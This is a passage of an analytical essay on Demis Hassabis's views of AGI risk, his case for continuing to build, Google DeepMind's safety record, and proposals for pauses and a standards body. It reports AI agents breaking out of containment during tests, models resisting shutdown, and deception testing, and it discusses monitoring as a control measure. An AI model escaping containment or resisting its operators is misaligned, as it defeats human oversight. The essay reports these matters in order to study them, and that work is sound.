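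A probability like this is a degree of belief. When Hinton says 10%, he means he is about as confident of disaster as he would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. He has not counted past cases, because there are none. Researchers can check a forecaster's judgement over many questions, since about one in ten of the events that a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen, but nobody can run that check on human extinction. Thirty more years of survival would not refute Hinton either, because he thinks survival is the more likely outcome.

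Hinton's estimate also means little without an event and a deadline, and he has varied both. On the radio he was estimating the chance of extinction, and on CBS the chance of AI taking control, which people might survive. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years. If the risk were the same every year, that would become about 28% over 30 years, which is above the range he gave the BBC. These differences are small given that he admits he is guessing, but they show that the exact figure should be given little weight.

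### Unknown, moderate and manageable

Hassabis tends to make three claims together: that nobody can quantify the risk, that it is moderate, and that people can manage it. He made all three, at least in outline, in his short answer to TIME. In the autumn of 2026 he told Mint that AI was "not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana", which also puts his view somewhere in the middle.

"Moderate" is a rough quantity, so nobody can call the risk moderate if nobody can quantify it at all. Hassabis could reply that people can judge the size of the risk roughly but not precisely, which would be consistent and would fit his remark that the risk is probably non-negligible. But anyone who can do that can also give a rough range.

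On PBS, Hassabis was confident that people could manage the risk "given enough time and effort", but a manageable risk can still be large. An infected wound may be easy to cure with antibiotics and still very likely to kill a patient who gets no treatment. Hassabis did not say on PBS how likely the world was to have enough time and make enough effort.

The overall risk depends heavily on it. Imagine that the chance of catastrophe is 2% if researchers get enough time and 30% if they do not. If they have an 80% chance of getting enough time, the overall risk is

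0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

If their chance of getting enough time falls to 50%, the overall risk rises to 16%. These figures are invented, but they show how someone could sincerely keep believing the problem is solvable even as the risk doubled.

Mint also reports that Hassabis finds it irresponsible to bring up problems without trying to solve them. "I'm very much in the solutions business," he said. That attitude may explain why, when asked how large the risk is, he so often talks about what people can do about it.

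### Declining to give a number

There is a good case for his refusal. A weather forecaster who says 10% can draw on thousands of similar days, but there is no such record for AGI. Giving a number is riskier still for Hassabis because newspapers would print a figure from the head of DeepMind as if it were a measurement, probably without the definition of catastrophe or the time period behind it. This has happened to Hinton, whose 10 to 20% appears in headlines more often than his admission that it is a wild guess.

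A further argument against giving a single number is that it treats the outcome as settled, when it still depends on what people do. Hassabis said at Stanford that much would depend on actions in the next few years, including those of companies like his. A forecast of catastrophe might itself change the outcome, by frightening governments into preventing it or persuading people that there was no point in trying.

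A viewer who hears "non-zero" cannot tell whether Hassabis means 1% or 30%. For eight billion people, that is the difference between 80 million and 2.4 billion expected deaths. A person might reasonably accept the smaller risk for the sake of curing most diseases and reject the larger one, so the decision whether to build AGI at all depends on the size of the risk. More safety research is worth funding at either figure, as long as it reduces the risk enough, and Gowers could argue for it while admitting that he did not know how worried to be.

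A range would avoid the false precision. "Somewhere between 2 and 20%" is vague but still rules out a lot, and Hassabis could widen the range until he was comfortable with it. He could also account for the effect of people's actions by giving two figures, as a doctor gives the odds with and without treatment.

Other people who run or work in frontier labs do give numbers, so holding such a position evidently doesn't prevent it. Basir reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of extremely bad effects from advanced AI at about 25%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the same company, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he added that the risk from the models then available was low. Anthropic did not adopt the estimate. Hubinger's figure may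 be wrong, but readers know what event he means, by when, and which systems he is worried about.

### Whether his view changed

Hassabis has openly shortened his estimate of when AGI will arrive. In December 2025 he still told Axios that it was five to ten years away. In May 2026 he told Axios that he expected it around 2030, possibly in 2029, and that the coming year of AI agents would be "a little bit like a practice run". By the autumn he was saying that AGI was two to three years away.

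His tone also became more urgent, though the contrast with 2024 exaggerates the shift. On PBS he was encouraged that people were starting to discuss the risks. At Stanford he said that society did not have long to prepare, and in July 2026 he called for urgent action in the "precious window before AGI arrives" (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). But an interview about a Nobel Prize is a natural place to be cheerful, and he had already sounded worried in November 2022, when he told Perrigo that some people in his field were like experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material".

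His stated view of the odds has barely changed. He called the risk unknown in both 2025 and 2026. He even uses the same words of reassurance, "I'm a big believer in human ingenuity," in both the PBS and Stanford transcripts. On this evidence, he has revised his predicted dates and speaks more forcefully, but nothing shows that he thinks catastrophe is more likely than he did in 2024.

Hassabis's own premises suggest that his estimate of the risk should have risen. In 2024 he said on PBS that he expected people to solve the problem if they had enough time and put in enough effort. He has since brought his forecast for AGI forward by several years. At Stanford he said that competition in the technology industry was probably the most ferocious it had ever been, and he told McDowell's audience that progress was "running ahead of the understanding of it". If time is shorter and understanding is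 falling behind, the condition he set in 2024 is harder to meet. He may, however, also have come to think that control is easier than he once believed, as he hinted to TIME, and in that case his estimate need not have risen.

An interviewer could find out whether Hassabis's view has changed since October 2024 without asking for a number, by asking whether he thinks the danger is greater or smaller now and whether controlling advanced systems looks harder or easier to him. His private estimates from DeepMind, if he ever made any, would be better evidence, provided that they referred to the same event and deadline on both dates.

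## The argument for continuing to build

Hassabis gives his reasons for building a technology he fears in pieces, in answers to different questions. Together they make an argument with four premises:

1. AGI would bring such large benefits, and the world's other problems are so pressing, that people need it.
2. AGI is coming, whoever builds it.
3. The outcome will be safer if careful builders are at the front.
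4. People can solve the technical problems "given enough time and effort".

If all four are true, careful builders such as Google DeepMind should carry on.

Hassabis says that the world needs AGI. In the TIME interview, he told Perrigo that he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. "It's almost like the cavalry," he said. "I think we need the cavalry today." He also told Nawaz on PBS in October 2024 that people can solve the technical problems.

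Hassabis leaves most of the other two premises unstated. He told Perrigo that AGI was "coming very soon", but did not add that others would build it if he stopped. He came closer in February 2026 when he said "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will", but he was talking about Google's search business, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*. As for careful builders, he told Mint that winning meant "helping humanity steward AGI into the world safely", and that this was the most important thing he could do over the next few years. He presumably thinks the outcome will be better if he is involved.

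The premises support the conclusion in two ways. If the world needs AGI and people can make it safe, somebody should build it even if nobody is racing. If AGI is coming anyway and careful builders make it safer, a careful builder should stay in the race even if AGI is a bad bet for humanity, much as a doctor who opposes a war might still serve in a field hospital. Hassabis uses both arguments, but they are hard to reconcile because a race uses up the time that safety work requires.

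### Whether the world needs AGI

Hassabis hopes for what he calls radical abundance, including cures and clean energy. He goes further on climate change, treating AI as nearly the only solution. He told Perrigo that he did not expect people to solve the problem without more technology, because they would not act together quickly enough.

His best evidence for these benefits is AlphaFold, which is not AGI. It only predicts the shapes of proteins, so nobody has to worry about it escaping human control. If specialised systems like it can provide most of the cures and materials, people can have them without the risk of AGI. Anyone weighing up AGI should therefore count only the benefits it would add to those of narrower AI.

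Hassabis can reply that specialised systems need a scientist to ask the right question. He regards coming up with hypotheses as the highest part of science, and an AGI that could do it might open up subjects that nobody has thought to investigate. But some of his forecasts do not depend on AI coming up with hypotheses. Lichtenberg reports his belief that Isomorphic Labs can make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient" by moving it from the laboratory to computer simulation. Hassabis has also acknowledged that science still needs "real-world loops", in which somebody tests the hypothesis by experiment, and AGI would share this limit. He made the remark at a summit in Dublin in autumn 2026, according to Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*.

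His argument about climate change raises a different problem for him. If people cannot cooperate quickly enough to cut emissions, it is hard to see why they would do so to make AGI safe. Yet in the same interview Hassabis told Perrigo that international standards and cooperation kept him awake at night. He could answer that AGI is an easier case because only a handful of companies and governments would have to agree, whereas almost everyone on earth burns fuel. That is fair, but those few companies are also fierce competitors.

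### The break-even chance of catastrophe

Hassabis told Perrigo that, under Google's guiding principle, the benefits of its work must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". One can calculate how small the risk from AGI would have to be to pass a weaker test, which requires only that the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

Let p be the chance that building AGI ends in catastrophe. Let B be the benefit if it does not and L the loss if it does, both measured against a world in which nobody ever builds AGI. The expected value of building is then

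(1 − p) × B − p × L

Building beats never building if this is above zero. Moving the terms that contain p to the other side gives B > p × (B + L), so the condition is

p < B / (B + L)

If the loss equals the benefit, building is worthwhile at any risk below 50%. That limit falls to 10% if the loss is nine times the benefit, and to 1% if it is 99 times the benefit.

By the same formula, a person who accepts Hinton's lower figure of 10% for p can favour building only if the loss is less than nine times the benefit. At his upper figure of 20%, the loss must be less than four times the benefit. Hassabis won't give a value for p, so nobody can check whether his position meets this condition.

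The limit therefore depends heavily on how L compares with B. Suppose AGI would double the healthy years that everyone alive has left, and a catastrophe would take those years away. The benefit and the loss are then equal, so the limit is 50%. Counting future generations leaves the limit at 50% if AGI would also double the value of their lives, because the benefit and the loss then grow in proportion.

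The loss greatly exceeds the benefit if people would eventually get most of AGI's benefits without it. For example, ordinary science might cure most diseases in a century or two. AGI would then bring the cures sooner, while extinction would take away everything people would have had without AGI. Someone who sets L at 99B thinks humanity's future is worth 99 times as much as the improvement AGI would make to it.

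The cavalry remark is an objection to this calculation, because it implies that a world without AGI is in serious trouble. Let q be the chance that something else causes an equally large catastrophe if nobody builds AGI, and assume that AGI would prevent it. The value of never building is then −q × L instead of zero, and the condition becomes

p < (B + q × L) / (B + L)

With L at 99B and q at 5%, the limit rises from 1% to almost 6%. This is the strongest argument Hassabis could draw from the remark. But only dangers as severe as AGI's count towards q, and the problems he usually mentions, disease and climate change, are unlikely to destroy humanity. AGI might also increase the other dangers, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen.

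### Building later

Most critics of the frontier labs want people to delay building AGI until they know how to control it. Few want it never to be built, so comparing continued development with abandoning it makes Hassabis's case look stronger than it is.

Suppose that waiting would reduce the chance of catastrophe from p₁ to p₂, at the cost of some of the benefit, c. Subtracting the expected value of building now from that of building later shows that waiting is better if

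p₁ − p₂ > (1 − p₂) × c / (B + L)

Suppose L is again 99B and the risk today is 0.9%. Building now beats never building, because 0.9% is under the limit. If waiting ten years would lose a tenth of the benefit, the right-hand side is just under 0.1 percentage points. Waiting is then clearly better if ten years of research would bring the risk down from 0.9% to 0.7%, even though building now also passes the first test. Someone who thinks the loss is no larger than the benefit would want a bigger reduction, between four and five percentage points if the risk began at 20%.

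Hassabis's optimism is a reason to wait. If time and effort will solve the technical problems, as he believes, then more time should reduce the risk a good deal. Someone who thinks control is impossible has less reason to want a delay, since research would achieve little, and has to argue for never building AGI.

The case against waiting is that people die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would result in 300 million additional deaths, or 3.75% of the eight billion people alive. Anyone who counts only deaths, and only among people alive now, should then oppose a delay unless it would cut the chance of extinction by almost four percentage points. The assumption that AGI would immediately prevent half of all deaths is very generous, given how long clinical trials take. If progress were slower,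 a delay would still result in additional deaths, but fewer of them would be among people alive today.

Hassabis doesn't object to delay as such. In January 2026 he said that shortages of memory chips and a decline in open research were slowing the industry, and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He has also said he would support a pause if his rivals joined it. His reason for not pausing alone must be that somebody else would go ahead.

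### Whether AGI is coming anyway

The biographer Sebastian Mallaby gives the fullest account of how Hassabis came to see himself as in a race. His book about Hassabis and DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). Five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

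Hassabis had instead hoped to gather the best AI researchers into one team, an idea that people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project, according to *Book review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's book. Such a team could have taken its time because it would have had no rivals trying to catch up.

DeepMind nevertheless helped to start the race. Its sale to Google in 2014 spurred Elon Musk and Sam Altman to work together, according to Fortune's notes to its podcast with Hassabis. In Mallaby's account, quoted in *Book review*, DeepMind then held a safety board meeting at Musk's company SpaceX, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to its plans. They used what they had heard against Hassabis by backing OpenAI. OpenAI later released ChatGPT in haste because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product.

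Google also planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, one of its competitors, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (Bonk, 2026). An investor may gain some influence over a rival, but the money also helps the rival build its next model sooner.

The builders' belief that AGI is inevitable can therefore be self-fulfilling. For example, each of five companies might be willing to stop if it expected the other four to stop. If each instead expects the others to continue, all five will continue and their predictions will be correct. Any one company can truthfully say that its withdrawal would make little difference, but that does not mean AGI would arrive on the same date if all five withdrew.

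The reply is that the five cannot speak for everyone. AFP names the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot among Google's competitors, and Hassabis told Perrigo that freely available models were already "pretty good". If American and British companies stopped, these other developers would probably continue, though perhaps more slowly.

Competition with China is a disputed reason to keep building. *Book review* suggests that companies mostly use it to justify a race they want for other reasons, since Musk and Altman started the race for reasons unrelated to China. It adds that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have signed nuclear treaties. An AI treaty would be hard to police because much of the work is writing software. But the industry also depends on scarce parts such as memory chips, which governments could restrict if they agreed to.

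Hassabis has good reason to think that AGI would be built without him, but much weaker reason to think that nothing could delay it. DeepMind is one of the few organisations whose choices affect when AGI arrives.

### Whether careful builders make it safer

Suppose AGI would lead to catastrophe 5% of the time if a careful lab built it first, and 15% of the time if a careless one did. If the careful lab leaves, the risk is 15%. If it stays and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 10%, so it should stay.

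Now suppose the careful lab's presence makes both labs hurry, which raises their figures to 10% and 20%. The average is 15% again, and the careful lab has achieved nothing by staying. If it also copies some of its rival's habits to keep up, it makes matters worse. The premise therefore holds only if the lab is safer than whoever would take its place, by enough to make up for the extra competition it causes.

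Google's experience with chatbots suggests that it can be hard to stay ahead while being careful. Google held its systems back because they made things up. OpenAI released ChatGPT first and forced Google to respond, and Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public had tolerated made-up answers far better than Google expected, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby.

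Hassabis could point out that chatbot errors are minor compared with the dangers of AGI, so a company might be relaxed about the errors and still be strict about the dangers. The commitments Google DeepMind has kept, and what it has done about dangerous models, would show whether it has been strict.

### The military pledge

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis got Google to promise not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. According to TBPN Digest, the safety terms of the sale also included an independent committee to oversee how Google deployed AGI. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. It removed that clause in February 2025, and Hassabis and James Manyika explained the new policy in a post on the company's blog.

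By the time Perrigo interviewed Hassabis two months later, Google was selling AI services, including DeepMind's technology, to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he answered.

One reason he gave was that the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could still assume that democratic values would win, so companies needed to work with governments. Another was that capable AI was available to everybody through freely downloadable models, so he regarded much of the technology as a commodity. For custom work, he said, DeepMind would concentrate on fields where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and he called helping there a moral duty.

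These are serious reasons for changing the policy. Someone who thinks an authoritarian state might otherwise dominate AI could believe that helping democratic armies makes the world safer. The emphasis on defence also answers part of the worry about weapons, though the services Google sells to armed forces are not limited to defence.

Hassabis was less convincing when he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". As he described them, Google weighs a project's benefits against its harms and respects international law and human rights. But in 2014 he had obtained a flat ban, which did not depend on weighing benefits and harms case by case. The ban was useful because it would hold even when Google had a strong reason to break it, but it lapsed when such reasons appeared.

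The point about commodities is also too broad. If a company can justify supplying an army because the army could get a similar system elsewhere, it can justify supplying almost any customer the same way.

Mallaby accepts that Hassabis has slipped on this commitment, according to TBPN Digest. The episode suggests that a promise from a careful builder inside a large company may last only as long as the company finds it convenient, and Hassabis would need AGI safety promises to last longer. The episode reveals little about how well DeepMind tests its models.

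### Safety reports, safeguards and a break-in

Google DeepMind was once known for publishing its research. Hassabis told Albergotti that there was now "so much commercial pressure" that companies could not share some of it as openly, which he called a shame but understandable. Secrecy may keep dangerous methods from people who would misuse them, but Hassabis gave commerce as the reason, and competitors who do not publish cannot check one another's work. He chose openness with AlphaFold, whose predictions DeepMind gave away, and told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that this was "obviously the right thing to do."

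People at other labs told Albergotti that secrecy made little difference because researchers changed jobs so often. AFP reported that John Jumper had left for Anthropic and another senior Google engineer, Noam Shazeer, for OpenAI, which gives that claim some support. Ideas may spread between rivals this way, but the public and independent researchers do not see them.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise Google had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google and other companies had agreed there to report publicly on the capabilities and risks of their most advanced models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and more detail after that. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and had tested the model rigorously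 with help from outside organisations, including the British government's AI Security Institute.

Google may have run the tests, but because it published the evidence late, people used the model for several weeks before anyone outside the company could judge how well it had been tested. A builder that wants the public to trust it as the careful one needs to publish that evidence by release.

The company also has safeguards. It published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it since. The framework lists abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Google tests its models for early signs of these abilities and has committed to tightening security or restricting a model's release if it comes close to having them. In September 2025 Google extended the framework to cover models that might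 resist their operators' attempts to direct them or shut them down, a risk very close to Hassabis's second danger.

Google writes this framework, interprets it and can change it. It has warned that it may not adopt every protection if other developers do not adopt similar ones. Even so, a company with written thresholds has committed to more than a company without them, because staff and critics can ask whether a model has crossed one.

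In April 2025, the month of the 60 Minutes broadcast, researchers at Google DeepMind published the paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), mistakes and structural risks, which arise when many people and systems interact. The list is longer than the two dangers Hassabis usually names, though the paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

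For misalignment they proposed two lines of defence, either of which could prevent disaster if the other failed. Developers should try to train a model to have the right aims, using other AI systems to help people judge answers too complicated to check alone. They should also assume that the training may have failed and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

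In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. This was a failure of containment, the second line of defence, which should work even if a model behaves badly. Outsiders can learn from Google's admission, but the incident makes it harder to argue that Google is the safer company to have in the lead.

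In Dublin that autumn, Hassabis said that recent hacking by autonomous agents had not been major. But he added that "systems are not healthy yet," according to Cybernews, and called on companies and governments to work relentlessly on secure sandboxes, closed environments where developers can test a system without giving it access to the outside world. Google DeepMind's researchers had recommended limiting a model's reach more than a year earlier, but companies evidently find this harder to do reliably at the speed they now work.

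This record supports a modest version of the premise. Google DeepMind has done safety research that a company indifferent to the risk would not have funded, and anyone can use what it publishes. But the record does not show that Google's racing makes the world safer. The lab has been worst at keeping promises that require it to give something up, and in a race it has to give up more to keep them.

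### Why Hassabis stayed at Google

The first reason was computing power. According to *Book review*, Hassabis disliked raising money and chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computers. Facebook offered more, but he decided that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Perrigo similarly argued in 2025 that only a few technology giants have the computers needed to create AGI, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit.

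That leverage matters to the claim that careful builders help. Hassabis can influence the most capable models only while he works for a company that can afford to train them, and such a company has shareholders and competitors. *Book review* describes considerable tension around 2017 between him and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who sounded short-sighted about AI's potential.

He also has reasons for staying that have little to do with Google. In April 2026 he told a London audience that he had a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" was much bigger than the commercial race. "I'm going to try," he said, according to *Forget the chatbot wars* (Ahmed, 2026). He added that people from "20 square miles of the U.S." should not be the only ones making AI, which was a reason for keeping the lab in London. A British lab may well bring a different outlook,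 although an American company owns this one and sets its budget.

Curiosity and ambition probably matter too. He told Perrigo that everything he had done was in pursuit of knowledge, and asked what could be a more exciting adventure. People who know him described him to Mint as so competitive that he could not bear to lose at table football. Both motives give him an incentive to accept his own argument, since it justifies what he has wanted to do since childhood, but they don't make it wrong.

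Hassabis told Mallaby in private that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, according to TBPN Digest. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book finds that every attempt to govern the technology had failed, from an independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work to Hassabis's hope for an international research centre modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. If he is right about himself, the claim that careful builders make AGI safer is doubtful even in his case, where it should be strongest. He could still argue that the outcome would have been worse without him.

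Mallaby himself now puts more faith in governments. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), he argues that the sooner they regulate AI, the better.

Since August 2026 Hassabis has also had less control over what Google builds. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, oversees its operations and the Gemini models, and reports directly to Pichai, according to Bonk. AFP quotes Hassabis as writing that the change would give him time to "focus on the big picture and help influence what is to come". He may have more influence on governments in his new position. But Kavukcuoglu now has the first say on decisions such as whether to delay a model for another month of tests, which weakens any argument that depends on Hassabis's own caution.

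### Time and effort

Hassabis did not tell PBS how much time or effort the technical problems would take. Without an estimate, his optimism is hard to dispute, because people can solve any solvable problem given enough time.

Racing reduces the time available to learn how to control AGI. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the midpoint of Hassabis's range for the arrival of AGI moved from about mid-2033 to spring 2029. If researchers in December 2025 needed seven more years to learn how to control AGI, they would finish a few months before the first date but nearly four years after the second.

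Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He may therefore feel slightly less hurried than he sounds. Still, he gave the dates as forecasts, and technical obstacles could delay AGI beyond them. In April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems.

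The companies are also trying to speed up progress further. On stage at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis spoke of the "self-improvement loop that we're all working on". He said it was not yet clear whether the loop could run without a person in it, and that it carried risks, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. If it works, the time left for safety research will shrink again. Dario Amodei, on stage with him, said people could address the risk if they all worked together, but something might go wrong if "we're all racing" too fast to put guardrails in place.

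Hassabis made his remark about slower progress being a good thing the same week. According to Albergotti, Google was then planning an unprecedented expansion of the data centres where it trains and runs its models. The company was spending heavily to remove a limit on progress that Hassabis had welcomed.

More effort can make up for some of the lost time. Twice as many researchers may solve a problem sooner, though seldom in half the time, and AI systems can do part of the work. But it matters which work they speed up. Suppose researchers are four years from AGI and six years from knowing how to control it. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, AGI arrives in two years and the means to control it in three. The dangerous gap is shorter, but AGI still comes first. To reverse the order, AI would have to speed up safety research more than one and a half times as much as it speeds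 up research on building AGI.

Hassabis proposed something of this kind in Dublin. He wanted developers to "asymmetrically power the defenders" by letting them use a new system, before its general release, to find and repair weaknesses in software. That would help against attackers but do less about loss of control, where the danger comes from the system itself and the defenders would have to rely on its help.

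The Google DeepMind paper of April 2025 also proposes using AI to help people supervise systems they can no longer follow unaided. It assumes that AI will improve fairly smoothly, without sudden large jumps, so that developers can try out each safeguard on a slightly weaker model before they need it for a stronger one. That is a sensible way to work, but each round takes time. A company that finishes every round before starting the next will fall behind one that does not, but Hassabis's argument requires the careful company to stay at the front.

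## When Hassabis would slow down

Hassabis has said more than once that he would like AI to advance more slowly. A company that agrees with him can stop developing more capable models whatever its rivals do (a unilateral pause) or only if they stop too (a conditional pause). A government can also impose a slowdown on companies whether or not they agree, for instance by forbidding them to train or release a model until inspectors have approved it.

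Hassabis has supported a conditional pause and, since July 2026, a slowdown coordinated by an official body. In his main remarks on the subject since the prize, he has not offered to pause unilaterally.

Hassabis had given this reason by February 2025, when he told Axios in Paris that rules on AI work only if most nations agree to them. He compared the problem to climate change, where he also saw less cooperation, and said, "That doesn't bode well." The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI safety, which critics already considered weak because it was unenforceable. Hassabis had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate. He did not mention slowing down, but he was discussing government rules, so his remarks are relevant to imposed slowdowns.

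### The pause question at Davos

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said. The journalist Robert Wright printed the exchange in his newsletter, and *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces Wright's account.

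Those remarks support a conditional pause, but Hassabis went on to describe a research collaboration. He said he had always dreamed that, as AGI approached, the world's best minds would take "the final steps" together in an international equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help work out what people wanted from the technology.

CERN's member countries share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone, and physicists from rival universities use them together. An AI version would remove much of the pressure to finish first, but its researchers would still be building AGI, so someone could support the CERN plan and oppose a halt. Hassabis answered "I think so" when Chang asked about a halt, but he may have meant mainly that he would welcome the slower, more scientific project he had in mind.

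He also made the condition stricter. A pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", he said, "at least on some kind of minimum standards". Agreement on minimum standards might not slow development. Every country might agree that developers must test their models for help with biological weapons, and the developers could pass the tests and go on racing. Getting every country to agree to stop would be far harder. Hassabis did not say which kind of agreement would be enough for DeepMind to pause.

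He returned to the subject that week in "The Day After AGI", an onstage conversation with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, where he suggested something milder than a pause, with a similar condition. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get the change right, "but that would require some coordination".

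Amodei, who expected AGI sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei he could just slow down. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement with them. His remedy was to stop selling advanced chips to China. That would leave a competition "between me and Demis", which he was very confident they could work out.

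If Amodei is right about chips, Hassabis's condition is too strict. A few American and British labs could pause together without waiting for China if Chinese developers were too far behind to catch up during the pause. Hassabis had told Bloomberg that an agreement within the West would be no use, but neither man pursued the difference on stage.

At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI takes longer. "I would prefer that," Hassabis said. "I think that would be better for the world." She replied that her two guests could do something about it.

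### The July 2026 essay

Hassabis set out a plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he published on 14 July 2026. He wrote that people could deal with the technical risks "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and that neither his field nor society was doing so.

He wanted the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. AI companies would likewise provide most of the funds, because the body would need first-rate engineers and enough computers to test large models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

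The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whichever country it came from and whether or not its developer had published it. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

At first, labs would voluntarily share each frontier model "up to 30 days before release". The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass guardrails. It would update these tests, perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the labs, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

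Hassabis added that the body could do more if the situation became serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say what finding would justify a slowdown, who would decide, how long it would last or what would happen to a lab that refused. Semafor reported that he had called for "potentially, a mandated pause", which goes further than his text because a body can coordinate a slowdown without the power to order one. The only thing he proposed to make compulsory was the test before release.

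That test need not slow labs down, because it lasts at most thirty days and a lab can train its next model while the finished one is being tested. By September 2026 the White House already had a voluntary review with the same limit, according to CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, but it had not published which models were eligible or how the review worked.

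A check before release also misses part of the danger that worries Hassabis. A lab might train a model that is very good at AI research and use it only internally, to design a successor. Because the lab hadn't released the model, it would have no obligation to the standards body, even though the model was speeding up progress and might escape. Hassabis wrote in the essay that people would need robust safeguards to keep control of self-improving systems. Of the powers he proposed, only the slowdown would clearly apply to an unreleased system.

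Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that the body would judge whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Soares is a little unfair, because a failed test would eventually keep a model off the American market. But his criticism holds for models still in development, for which the plan has only the clause about a slowdown.

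Hassabis wanted the watchdog running within months, ideally "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He had already briefed the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. A recent dispute had helped his case. The administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". The episode also showed that a government can stop a lab very quickly without waiting for other countries.

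### The response to Amodei's essay

Amodei went further in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities, though not halt training. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

Amodei also explained what researchers would do with the time, which Hassabis had left vague. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believed that an extra year or two of that research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

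His plan has three steps, though he did not insist on following them in order. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees' access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

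Hassabis replied on X the next day that "the direction is correct", though "the details need working through", and he connected the plan with his own standards body. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* prints the post in full. He endorsed a coordinated slowdown in general terms but promised nothing on Google's behalf. By then he was less able to make such a promise, because he had given up the daily running of DeepMind in August.

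Others wanted governments to make the decision instead of companies. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, who advises Anthropic, wrote that the speed of frontier research was "too important to be left to the labs". Senator Bernie Sanders called for a treaty between the United States and China to pause advanced AI. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* quotes both.

### What Google has agreed to

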